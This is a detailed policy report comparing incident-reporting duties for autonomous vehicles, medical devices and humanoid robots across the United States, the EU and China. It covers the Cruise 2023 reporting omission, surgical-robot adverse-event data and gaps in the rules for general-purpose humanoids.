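The 2025 version of the order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, and nothing has replaced it. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* instead gives an expiry date of April 2026, which would fit the April 2023 version.

Federal agencies need clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, to collect information from the public. The office cleared the order for three years on 6 March 2023. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in early March 2026, described the clearance as current. By late May the agency was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the clearance had expired in between. Nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid clearance number, so a company that failed to report a crash that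 April might have a defence. Companies evidently kept reporting, since NHTSA's public files include reports up to 15 May.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to withdraw. According to Mondaq, the agency first promised a proposal for November 2025 but had not published one by late May 2026.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order for automated driving systems with a national crash database. Manufacturers would have to report a crash within 10 days of learning of it or 30 days of the crash, whichever was later. Crashes that only damaged property would no longer have to be reported unless an airbag deployed or a vehicle was towed. Brooks (2026) objected in testimony to a House committee that an earlier draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and omitted events other than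 crashes.

The bill would require manufacturers to report every quarter how many miles their vehicles drove with the automation on, which NHTSA does not collect. This requirement would end after five years. A rival bill, described in Congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act*, would also require them to break down mileage by model, software version and type of road, and to give details of every unplanned stoppage.

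The SELF DRIVE Act passed its first vote by 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors voted against it. In June, the law firm Covington still considered the path to a federal framework uncertain. A separate transport bill, which a House committee approved in May, would require operators of commercial automated vehicles, such as driverless trucks, to report incidents.

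### California and the trouble with disengagements

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began collecting data years before NHTSA did. A company that tests autonomous vehicles there has had to report within 10 days any collision that causes injury or property damage, however small the damage. It also had to submit a yearly count of disengagements, which are moments when the automation hands over control because of a failure or the test driver takes over for safety.

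Counting disengagements can reveal problems before they cause crashes, but a few disengagements can change how companies rank against each other. Journalists published rankings based on each company's miles per disengagement. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo and Cruise, two American robotaxi developers, with 18,050 miles per disengagement. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles in the state and recorded six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles and recorded 110. With three more disengagements over the same distance, Baidu would have ranked behind Waymo.

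The ranking would have meant little even with more miles. A company could improve its score by testing on quiet, wide roads. Companies also judged differently which takeovers were needed for safety. The worst effect was that a company that wanted a good score had a reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over early. Waymo and Cruise publicly criticised the measure. The measure also became less useful as the technology improved, because a driverless car has no test driver to take over and the count did not cover commercial service.

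The state's latest rules, which the DMV first proposed in April 2025, replace the disengagement count with reports of more specific events. Companies report failures that stop the automation from driving reliably, vehicles that get stuck in traffic and episodes of hard braking, as well as the miles they have driven. Hard braking is a rough measure of near misses that a sensor can detect using a fixed threshold. Companies shouldn't be ranked by it, because they can still lower the number by making their cars brake more gently, which might cause a collision.

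The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from requiring their own reports of crashes that the national database covers, unless the state rule was identical to the federal one. The ban doesn't seem to cover hard braking without a crash, so California could perhaps keep collecting the braking data that NHTSA declined to ask for.

### What Cruise left out

The most serious known breach of the reporting rules followed a crash in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran her over. The robotaxi stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

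Cruise met officials from NHTSA and the DMV the next day and described the first impact but not the dragging. Its early written reports to NHTSA under the standing order also omitted the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video to officials, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full recording and received it on 13 October.

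Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting with NHTSA. Staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned what it showed. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the firm's milder account.

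The penalties came from four authorities:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, fined it $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 and required closer supervision of its reporting.
- The Justice Department collected a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024 under an agreement to defer prosecution.

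The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for Cruise, in which its owner, General Motors, had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did the company much more harm. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, recalled the software in 950 vehicles and dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Because of the reporting duty, NHTSA heard about the crash almost immediately. But the most important fact reached the DMV only because two agencies were looking at the same crash and compared what they knew. The omission was easy to prove once someone asked for the complete video. When a humanoid robot falls in a shop or a home, there may be only one agency involved, or none, and the maker may hold the only recording.

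NHTSA has since declined to make independent verification part of the order. It argues that verification would delay the first report, and that it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints from the public. This is reasonable for road crashes, which police often attend, but it would work less well for humanoids because no comparable authority routinely attends when a robot falls.

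Some reports also arrive late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many reports months after the crashes. Tesla said that a fault in its data collection had caused the delay and that it had fixed the fault.

### Europe and the United Nations

In Europe an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and reporting is a condition of the approval. Under EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer has a month to report a safety-critical occurrence, such as a crash that injures someone. Once a year it also submits totals relative to hours of operation or distance driven.

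The European deadline of one month is much longer than NHTSA's five days, so the American regulator would probably hear first if a bad update were causing crashes. But the yearly European report includes exposure data, which the American order doesn't require. This lets a European authority tell whether the crash rate is rising or there are just more vehicles on the road.

The quality of a crash report depends on what the vehicle recorded. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, requires a data storage system for automated driving. This system logs when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. These records are normally enough to determine whether the car or the person was in control. A separate event data recorder, compulsory in all new EU cars since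 July 2024, stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash.

Neither device has to store camera images. Investigators could learn from them that a car was driving itself and braked late, but not whether the software had mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow. (A humanoid's event recorder would need to capture more, since its arms can injure someone while it stands still.)

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved a global regulation for automated driving systems, Covington reports. The EU, China, Japan and the United States supported it. The regulation is meant to harmonise performance requirements and the methods for checking them. The drafts also included monitoring and reporting by manufacturers once vehicles are in use. The regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

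### China

China's clearest crash-reporting requirement applies to automated vehicles being tested on public roads. Under rules that three ministries issued in 2021, the company running the test must tell the provincial and city authorities within 24 hours about a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. It must also submit a full analysis within five working days of the police deciding who was at fault. A company that does not report can lose its right to test for up to two years.

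The same rules require a test vehicle to keep data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure. The data includes video from all around the vehicle, what the sensors detected, any faults and any commands from a remote operator. This requirement is much closer to what the family in Xiangyang needed than anything in China's general product-safety rules.

Three more recent documents apply to cars on sale to the public. In February 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a notice on connected vehicles that tightened control over driver assistance, recalls and remote software updates. A mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, sets safety requirements for driving automation from January 2027. Another, GB 44497-2024, has required new models with automated driving to carry a data recorder since January 2026.

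Of the three, only the notice appears to require carmakers to report accidents to the authorities. The two standards govern how the vehicle behaves and what it stores, so a car could record a crash without either standard requiring its maker to disclose the recording. China publishes nothing comparable to NHTSA's monthly files, so outsiders can't use its reports to look for patterns across manufacturers.

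### What the data made possible

The best-known use of American crash data is Waymo's comparison of its robotaxis with human drivers. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The crash reports alone are not enough to calculate that figure. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the crash totals cannot be read as rates. Waymo could calculate a rate because it knows its own mileage, which it chooses to publish, but outsiders cannot calculate one for a company that keeps its mileage secret.

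In 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It considers the order a way to find defects rather than to rate companies' safety, and it can ask for a company's mileage once it has opened an investigation. This is defensible if the order is used only to decide whether to investigate a particular crash, but without mileage data, a regulator can't easily tell whether a rising number of crashes signals a safety problem or just reflects a growing fleet.

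Waymo's comparison also has to account for crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. NHTSA researchers have estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raised the human crash rate in earlier versions of the comparison to allow for this. If the 82% figure includes the same correction, removing it would lower the figure to about 74%, so the overall result does not depend on the correction.

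Waymo did the analysis itself, so some scepticism is reasonable. In an earlier study based on insurance claims, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers. Waymo was involved in that study too, but it has less influence over whether an injured person makes a claim than over how its own staff describe a crash.

### Do better sensors make a company look worse?

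Companies with better sensors tend to report more crashes because they learn of more of them. A robotaxi's cameras record every scrape. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance and no data connection may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the assistance was on. In the first data that NHTSA published, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 Level 2 crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, so these counts are weak evidence of which system was safer.

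The order can favor companies that know less about their vehicles' crashes. A company must report what it learns, but NHTSA does not require it to seek further details after its first report. A carmaker that saved money on data connections would learn of fewer crashes, so it would report fewer and have a cleaner public record.

The bias is probably smaller for severe crashes. A company is likely to hear about a death from the police, a lawyer or a journalist even if the car sent no data, and the order defines notice broadly enough to include all of these. Comparisons that use only deaths or serious injuries are therefore fairer than comparisons of all crashes, though they need far more miles of driving to give reliable results. NHTSA also catches some of the crashes companies miss by checking police reports and complaints.

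The bias is also weaker between robotaxi companies than between ordinary carmakers, because all robotaxis need elaborate sensors to drive. In Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers, the bias probably makes Waymo look worse, because its cars record minor injuries that a human driver might never report.

Humanoids may be closer to ordinary cars in this respect. A maker may learn within seconds whenever one of its connected warehouse robots falls, but learn of an offline household robot's fall only if the owner reports it. If the authority compared raw totals, the warehouse model could look more dangerous even if it fell less often.

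## How does malfunction reporting for medical devices work?

Makers of medical devices have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, even if they have found no defect. Neither American crash reporting for autonomous vehicles nor the EU's accident duty for consumer products covers near misses. Device regulators require more because checks before sale miss many problems. More than a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices that regulators approved over the last decade later had serious recalls, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

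### The American recurrence test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Its reporting rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A manufacturer must report when information from any source reasonably suggests one of two things, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*:

- one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury
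- one of its devices malfunctioned, and the same malfunction, if it happened again in that device or a similar one, would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to play a part in doing so

The FDA's guidance, *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), explains how to apply the second test. The FDA presumes that the malfunction will recur, so the maker only has to judge whether a recurrence would be likely to lead to death or serious injury. "Likely" is a low threshold here, because a malfunction is reportable if the chance of either is "not remote".

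Suppose a clinic uses a humanoid robot that counts as a medical device to help stroke patients practise standing. If an ankle motor cut out and the robot fell onto an empty mat, the maker would have to report the fall because a patient normally stands there. If the robot's voice froze mid-sentence, the maker probably would not have to report it.

Once a malfunction has killed or seriously injured someone, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, so the maker must report every later occurrence. This duty lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury from the same malfunction, or until the maker has good data showing that the risk is remote. The maker must report a malfunction even if the fault is fixed during routine servicing.

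The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim in the labelling. Applied to general-purpose robots, this definition would settle some disputes about what counts as a malfunction. If a maker claimed in the labelling that its robot walks safely around pets, and the robot stepped on a cat, that would be a malfunction even if no other specification mentioned pets.

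Under American rules, the maker of a medical device must report a serious injury even if user error caused it. The guidance asks for these reports because mistakes often reflect problems with the labelling, controls or design. If the robot at the Xiangyang museum had been a medical device under these rules, its maker would probably have had to report the injury, even though an attendant had misjudged the distance. The definition of a serious injury includes harm that needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. If user error was the sole cause and nobody was seriously hurt, the maker only has to keep a record.

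The maker still decides first whether a malfunction has to be reported. It need not report one if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. But it must keep the reasoning on file, where an FDA inspector can later read it.

### Deadlines and hospitals

The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report an event, starting when any of its employees becomes aware of it, including a salesperson who hears about a fall in conversation. The period probably does not start if the fall is recorded only in a server log that no employee has read.

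The deadline is 5 working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has requested such reports in writing. This deadline would probably apply to a maker if a trend in its data showed that it urgently had to withdraw a walking update from every clinic.

The manufacturer also has to investigate each event, evaluate its cause and fill gaps in reports from other people. If it can't fill a gap, it must explain what it tried. These duties are considerably stricter than those in NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

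Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must also file reports, within 10 working days. If a device may have caused a death, they report it to both the FDA and the manufacturer, according to CustomsMobile's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*, which reproduces the regulation. They report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Hospitals also send the FDA an annual report.

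Hospitals may report malfunctions that caused no serious harm, but they don't have to. If a therapy robot fell onto an empty bed, a nurse could have it stood up again without telling the manufacturer, whose duty to report would then never begin. Patients and individual doctors have no duty to report either. Importers must tell the manufacturer within 30 days about malfunctions that meet the recurrence test.

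Sending injury reports through the manufacturer delays them and gives the manufacturer control over the first account of what happened. Tomes, who owns a company that analyses device reports, argues in RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance of device* that doctors should have to report faulty devices directly to the FDA and send the manufacturer a copy.

### Serious incidents and trends in the European Union

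The EU's Medical Device Regulation, Regulation 2017/745, defines an "incident" as a malfunction, inadequate instructions, an unwanted side effect or a user error that the device's ergonomics helped cause. An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. The phrase "might have led" covers near misses, much as the recurrence test does. An operator's carelessness alone seems to fall outside the definition, so the European rule is narrower than the American one on operator error.

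Under Article 87, the manufacturer has 15 days to report a serious incident to the national authority. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* lists shorter limits of 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the same time. It must also tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could affect the investigation, and the AI Act has a similar rule.

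Article 88 deals with minor events, which would be far more common with walking robots. A manufacturer reports a statistically significant increase in their frequency or severity, rather than each event, if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk and lead to unacceptable danger. The manufacturer must decide in advance on the expected frequency, the observation period and the statistical method.

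Suppose the maker of a therapy humanoid expects 10 harmless stumbles per quarter across its fleet. If stumbles are independent, 15 or more would occur by chance in about 8% of quarters, so a quarter with 15 is weak evidence that anything has changed. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about 0.3% of quarters, so the maker should suspect a real change, perhaps from a software update. But if the robots had worked twice as many hours, 20 stumbles would be the expected number. Trend reporting therefore needs exposure data, such as hours worked. It would spare authorities thousands of reports of harmless stumbles.

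The weakness is that the manufacturer sets its own baseline. A company that predicted 30 stumbles per quarter could have 25 and report nothing. Authorities would have to check the prediction against test results or similar robots.

These reports are supposed to go into Eudamed, the EU's database of medical devices, but the part for incident reports has been delayed. Four other parts became compulsory on 28 May 2026, six months after the European Commission declared them functional. The incident part had not yet been declared functional by then, and manufacturers still had to use national systems. The certification body BSI had expected the declaration in the third quarter of 2026, but there seems to be no announcement of it. With the same six-month gap, even a declaration in September 2026 would probably not have made the incident part compulsory until March 2027.

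### China's 2018 measures

China's measures on monitoring adverse events from medical devices date from 2018, took effect on 1 January 2019, and do not seem to have been replaced since. A suspicion is enough to require a report, and the measures cover events that caused, or could have caused, serious injury or death.

In China, the company that holds a device's registration, the device's distributors, and the hospitals and other institutions that use it must all report to a national monitoring system. A Chinese hospital therefore reports a serious injury to the authorities itself, whereas an American one normally tells only the manufacturer. The Chinese deadline is 7 days for a death and 20 days for a serious injury or an event that could have caused a serious injury or death.

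*Global pharmacovigilance reporting* instead gives a 24-hour deadline for deaths. That figure may come from the rule for clusters, in which one device harms or threatens several people at around the same time and place. The company or hospital must notify the provincial authorities of a cluster within 12 hours and report each case within 24.

For a device approved through China's special route for innovative products, the registration holder must report every adverse event, however minor, during the first registration period, which is normally five years. This rule is an attractive model for humanoids because regulators know least about a new type of machine in its first few years. But the measures define an adverse event as one that happens in normal use, so a company could argue that an attendant who starts the wrong routine is not using the robot normally.

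The table compares the manufacturer's deadlines, in calendar days unless stated otherwise.

| What happened | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated | 20 days |
| Malfunction that hurt nobody but could have done so seriously | 30 days | 15 days | 20 days |
| Danger to many people | 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 2 days | 12 hours for a cluster |
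| More minor events than expected | No separate report | Trend report | Periodic risk report |

### What surgical robots left on record

Among devices with a long record of malfunction reports, surgical robots are the closest to humanoids. They are teleoperated by a surgeon, who controls every movement of the instruments from a console. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) searched 2.9 million records from 2000 to 2013 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. They wrote software to extract details from the free text and checked its results by hand.

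They found 10,624 reports, of which 144 concerned deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 had a different label or none. Without the recurrence test, the FDA might never have received most of these reports. The study sorted the faults into overlapping classes:

| Class of fault | Reports | Of which injuries | Of which deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
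| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as broken cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

Unintended operation is the most relevant class for humanoids, because it includes movements that began without the surgeon's command. It also includes instruments that did not work, so fewer than 1,078 robots moved by themselves. In a system error, the robot's safety checks detected a problem and stopped it. Surgeons then switched to another technique in more than 60% of cases, but nobody can take over in the same way when a humanoid stops in mid-stride.

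The reports contain much less information about causes. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 86 deaths by hand. The reporters had attributed half of them to the inherent risks of surgery and gave no cause for almost a third. Of 410 injuries, 62% involved a device malfunction. Some reports had the wrong label, including 160 that described an injured patient but were not labeled "injury".

In one report, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The team had little training for this, and the surgeon chose to move the camera by hand instead of changing technique. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. If the form had only one field for the cause, the report would have left out most of these details.

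The study's data ends in 2013, when a single product, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, dominated the field, so its figures are weak evidence of how safe current surgical robots are. The FDA is still working out its guidance on surgical robots, which is among its priorities for the 2027 financial year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### Late, vague and missing reports

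Manufacturers often miss the 30-day deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined the first reports that manufacturers submitted to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. These roughly 4.4 million reports covered 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions.

The researchers compared the date the manufacturer learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers sent 71% of reports on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. At least 600,000 reports were late. The true number is probably higher, because some of the reports without valid dates must also have been late and the database does not mark which reports were due in 5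 working days.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. This is fairly encouraging, because the FDA could greatly reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

Reports filed on time can still be useless. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a newer BMJ study of summary reports, which each cover several events. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended an older summary programme, which had kept many reports out of public view, but it continued to allow summaries through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summaries, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. In 38%, it had chosen "insufficient information" for the device problem. In 11%, it had wrongly stated that the summary covered a single event, so anyone counting events from the reports would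 miss nearly 12,000 of them.

Other events never reach the manufacturer. A federal review cited in CEPR's *FDA fails to protect Americans from medical device industry* found that hospitals' own incident systems captured only about 14% of the harm that a sample of Medicare patients suffered in October 2008. The review covered all harm, not just harm from devices, but a hospital is unlikely to report an event it has not recorded. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), an editorial published with Everhart's study recommends using data from routine care to look for harm. This would be harder for household humanoids, because when someone breaks a wrist, hospital records rarely identify the robot involved.

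### Why counts are not rates

The number of reports about surgical robots grew about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations grew only 10-fold. The rate of reported deaths and injuries stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations, so the rise in reports is not good evidence that the robots became more dangerous. Much of the growth was in malfunction reports. The manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the robots' safety received a lot of publicity in 2013.

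Even a rate can mislead if many events go unreported. Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated 0.46 malfunctions per 100 operations from the FDA's data, while surgical centres that published their own experience averaged 3 per 100. Most malfunctions probably never reached the FDA, although these centres may instead have had unusually unreliable robots.

Comparing types of fault is no easier. Between June and October 2026, the FDA received 21,175 reports coded "unintended movement" for devices of all kinds, according to openFDA, the agency's data service. It received nearly eight times as many, 162,212, about implants that failed to fuse with bone. These counts don't show which devices are more dangerous, because they don't include how many of each were in use.

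Regulators have still found serious problems by looking for patterns in the reports. From 2005 to 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports about infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. It found similar faults in pumps from several manufacturers, including software errors and confusing controls, and in 2010 it began asking for more safety evidence before sale. A regulator that received reports from every humanoid maker could look for shared faults in the same way.

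The recall of Philips Respironics' breathing machines shows how slowly the process can work. Sound-absorbing foam in the machines could break down into particles and gases that patients might inhale. The company announced the recall, which covered millions of machines, in June 2021. FDA inspectors later found that it had known of problems with the foam since at least 2015. Yet between 2011 and April 2021 it filed only 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none of which described an injury or death.

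Reports rose sharply after the recall, and by the end of September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone, and the publicity must have prompted many of them. A regulator that had waited for a high count would have acted only after the recall. The useful evidence was in the first few complaints and the company's own tests, and the company had judged most of it not worth reporting.

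### When a humanoid is a medical device

These duties apply to a humanoid only if it is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. American law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The EU's definition also includes products that compensate for an injury or disability, and China's is similar. Regulators infer the maker's intention from advertisements, instructions and design, so a maker can't avoid these duties by printing "not a medical device" on a robot that it sells for stroke therapy.

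A humanoid that guides patients through prescribed exercises after a stroke would be a medical device in all three places. One that lifts patients from a bed into a wheelchair probably would be too, since the FDA already regulates powered patient lifts. A robot that carries linen around a hospital would not be. If it fell on a patient, the hospital would not have to report the injury under the device rules, although it would have to if a therapy robot caused the same injury.

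Home-care robots are harder to classify. A companion robot that chats with a widower and reminds him to drink water is probably an ordinary consumer product. If the maker advertises that the same robot detects early dementia, the robot has a medical purpose. In the EU, a robot that fetches a glass for someone who can't walk might count as a medical device because it compensates for a disability, but only if its maker intended it for that purpose.

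Software added after the sale could also change which reporting duties apply. If another company releases a physiotherapy app for a general-purpose humanoid, the app may itself be a medical device, with that company as its manufacturer. The company would then have to report dangerous malfunctions of the app, but the robot's maker would hold the joint and balance data needed to explain them. If the robot's maker had never promoted medical use, it could argue that the medical device rules didn't require it to report anything.

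In the United States, the FDA regulates household robots that have a medical purpose, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates those that don't. If a faulty motor made a medical robot fall when nobody was nearby, its maker would have to consider what would happen if it fell again with someone there in deciding whether to report the fall. The maker of an identical robot without medical claims would have to report the fall only if it pointed to a defect or an unreasonable risk. Medical claims can also mean a review before sale, so many makers will probably prefer to advertise companionship.

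## Which humanoid failures does no current rule capture?

Tracing one hypothetical failure through all of these duties is the easiest way to see their limits. A maker sends a software update overnight to every humanoid of one model. The next morning, one of the robots swings its arm and knocks down a bystander, who is bruised but needs only first aid and misses no work.

The robot is general-purpose, and its manufacturer makes no medical claims for it. It is sold to families as well as businesses, so consumer-product law very probably covers it. The accident happens in February 2027, just after the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Workplace rules vary within the EU, so the table uses Germany's. In the American column, the CPSC regulates consumer products and the FDA regulates medical devices.

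| Where, and who is hurt | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six settings: report from the maker | To the CPSC within 24 hours, if its information points to a hazard | To the authorities wherever it sold the model, immediately, if the model breaks machinery rules and is a risk; separate accident notice disputed | To its provincial market regulator within 2 working days, if the robot could seriously injure someone |
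| Private home: a guest | No other report | No other report | No other report |
| Factory: a worker | None from the employer | None from the employer | Employer to county officials within 1 hour: disputed |
| Rented show in a shopping centre: a shopper | Rental company to the CPSC within 24 hours: disputed | Rental company to the maker and the authorities, immediately: disputed | Rental company to the market regulator within 2 working days and county officials within 1 hour: both disputed |
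| Hospital ward: a patient | None from the hospital; if the robot is a medical device, maker to the FDA within 30 days | None from the hospital; if a medical device, maker to the national authority within 15 days | Hospital to county officials within 1 hour: disputed; if a medical device, maker and hospital to the monitoring system within 20 days |
| Pavement: a pedestrian | None from the robot's operator | None from the operator | Operator to county officials within 1 hour: disputed |
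| University laboratory: a student | None from the university | None from the university | University to county officials within 1 hour: disputed |

In the United States and Europe, no rule clearly requires anyone at the scene to report the accident. The maker might have to report it, but only if it learns what happened and concludes that the model is dangerous.

### Where the answer is disputed

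Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, whether a bruise requires an accident notice depends on whether it is serious. The regulation covers "serious adverse effects" on a person's health and safety, "permanent or temporary, including injuries". An authority could rely on the second phrase to require a notice, but the maker would have the better argument, because "serious" would mean little if it included bruises.

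The maker has less room to dispute the cause. The European Commission's non-binding *EU General Product Safety Regulation Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* explains that a maker must report an accident once the circumstances suggest a possible causal link with the product's safety, before it has assessed whether the product is dangerous. The Commission gives a person falling over a toy on the floor as an example of an accident that a maker need not automatically report. A robot hitting someone is very different, so this accident falls outside the reporting rule only because the injury is mild.

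The FAQ also makes it more likely that the regulation covers robot shows. It includes products to which consumers are "directly exposed during a service", which seems to describe a shopper standing in front of a dancing robot. The rental company's duty is less clear. If it hands the robot to the shopping centre, it seems to be a distributor. If its staff run the show and take the robot away afterwards, it can argue that it supplied only entertainment. American and Chinese rental companies could make a similar argument.

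China's one-hour reporting deadline is disputed because the accident rules set no clear minimum severity. However, few employers would report a minor injury such as a bruise, and few county officials would want them to.

In the hospital, the maker's duty to report the swing depends on whether it advertises the robot for therapy or only for jobs such as carrying linen. The maker of a therapy robot would have to report the swing in all three jurisdictions, because a similar blow could seriously injure a patient. The case would be harder if a hospital used the robot for therapy without the maker's encouragement.

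The university bought its robot, so European machinery law should apply. It might not apply if the university had built the robot itself. The 2021 proposal for the Machinery Regulation excluded machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*). A maker could hardly use that exclusion for a model it also sells to families.

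It is hard to identify an American authority that should receive a report when a humanoid robot hits a pedestrian on the pavement. Crash reporting covers vehicles developed for public roads, and workplace injury reporting does not cover a pedestrian who does not work for the robot's operator. Ingold (2026) argues in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that it is unclear which agency should receive, analyse and act on reports about such robots under current American law. The CPSC could receive the maker's notice about a model that families buy, but a courier company whose robot hit a pedestrian would not have to tell the CPSC, the maker or anyone else.

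### A death, a near miss, a remote driver and a cyberattack

If the bystander dies, the American employer must report the death to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, within 8 hours. In the other American settings, the operator is still not clearly required to report, though a similar rule might apply to the laboratory if the student was also a university employee. A death makes a much larger difference in Europe, where the maker would have to file an accident notice if it happened in the home, and probably in the other five settings too. The German employer would also have to report it. In China, the duty to report within one hour becomes hard to dispute everywhere except in the home, where no organisation is running the robot.

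If the arm misses, the European accident notice and China's one-hour report are clearly not due. The maker's duties in the first row stay the same because they depend on the danger, not an injury, but the maker is much less likely to hear about a miss. A medical-device maker that learned of one would still have to report it in all three jurisdictions.

Suppose instead that a remote driver swings the arm by mistake and the robot works as specified. The American maker could deny there was a hazard, although the CPSC might blame a control that makes such mistakes easy. In Europe, the maker would probably not have to file the machinery notice if the robot met the rules. China's two-day report is harder to avoid, because that duty does not mention defects. In the American ward, even a medical-device maker would only have to keep a record, since user error was the sole cause and nobody was seriously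 hurt.

A cyberattack changes the reporting duties in all six European settings. If the attacker used a flaw in the robot, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to submit an early warning within 24 hours, then two fuller reports. The Act excludes medical devices, so a therapy robot in the ward would be an exception. In China, rules from 2021 give makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and these probably cover a connected humanoid. The United States has no comparable duty for robot makers. Ingold mentions a law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours. It might cover a large hospital, but not a family or a dance-show company.

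### What falls through

Injury thresholds make reporting depend on luck. In the American factory, the employer does not have to report because the worker only had bruises. If the worker had hit a steel table while falling and been hospitalized, the employer would have had to report it to OSHA within 24 hours, even though the update and the danger to the next worker would have been the same. If the robot's swing had missed, no employer in any of the three jurisdictions would have had to report it.

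Several duties also depend on the robot's intended use, which a general-purpose robot does not have. The American ward is the clearest example, since whether a blow there requires an FDA report can depend on how the maker advertises the robot. If the maker sold this model only to businesses, the American column would be almost empty. The European accident notice would probably no longer be required either, because the Commission's FAQ excludes products that are exclusively for professionals and that consumers are unlikely to use. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2023) largely avoids this problem by protecting "persons, in particular consumers and professional users".

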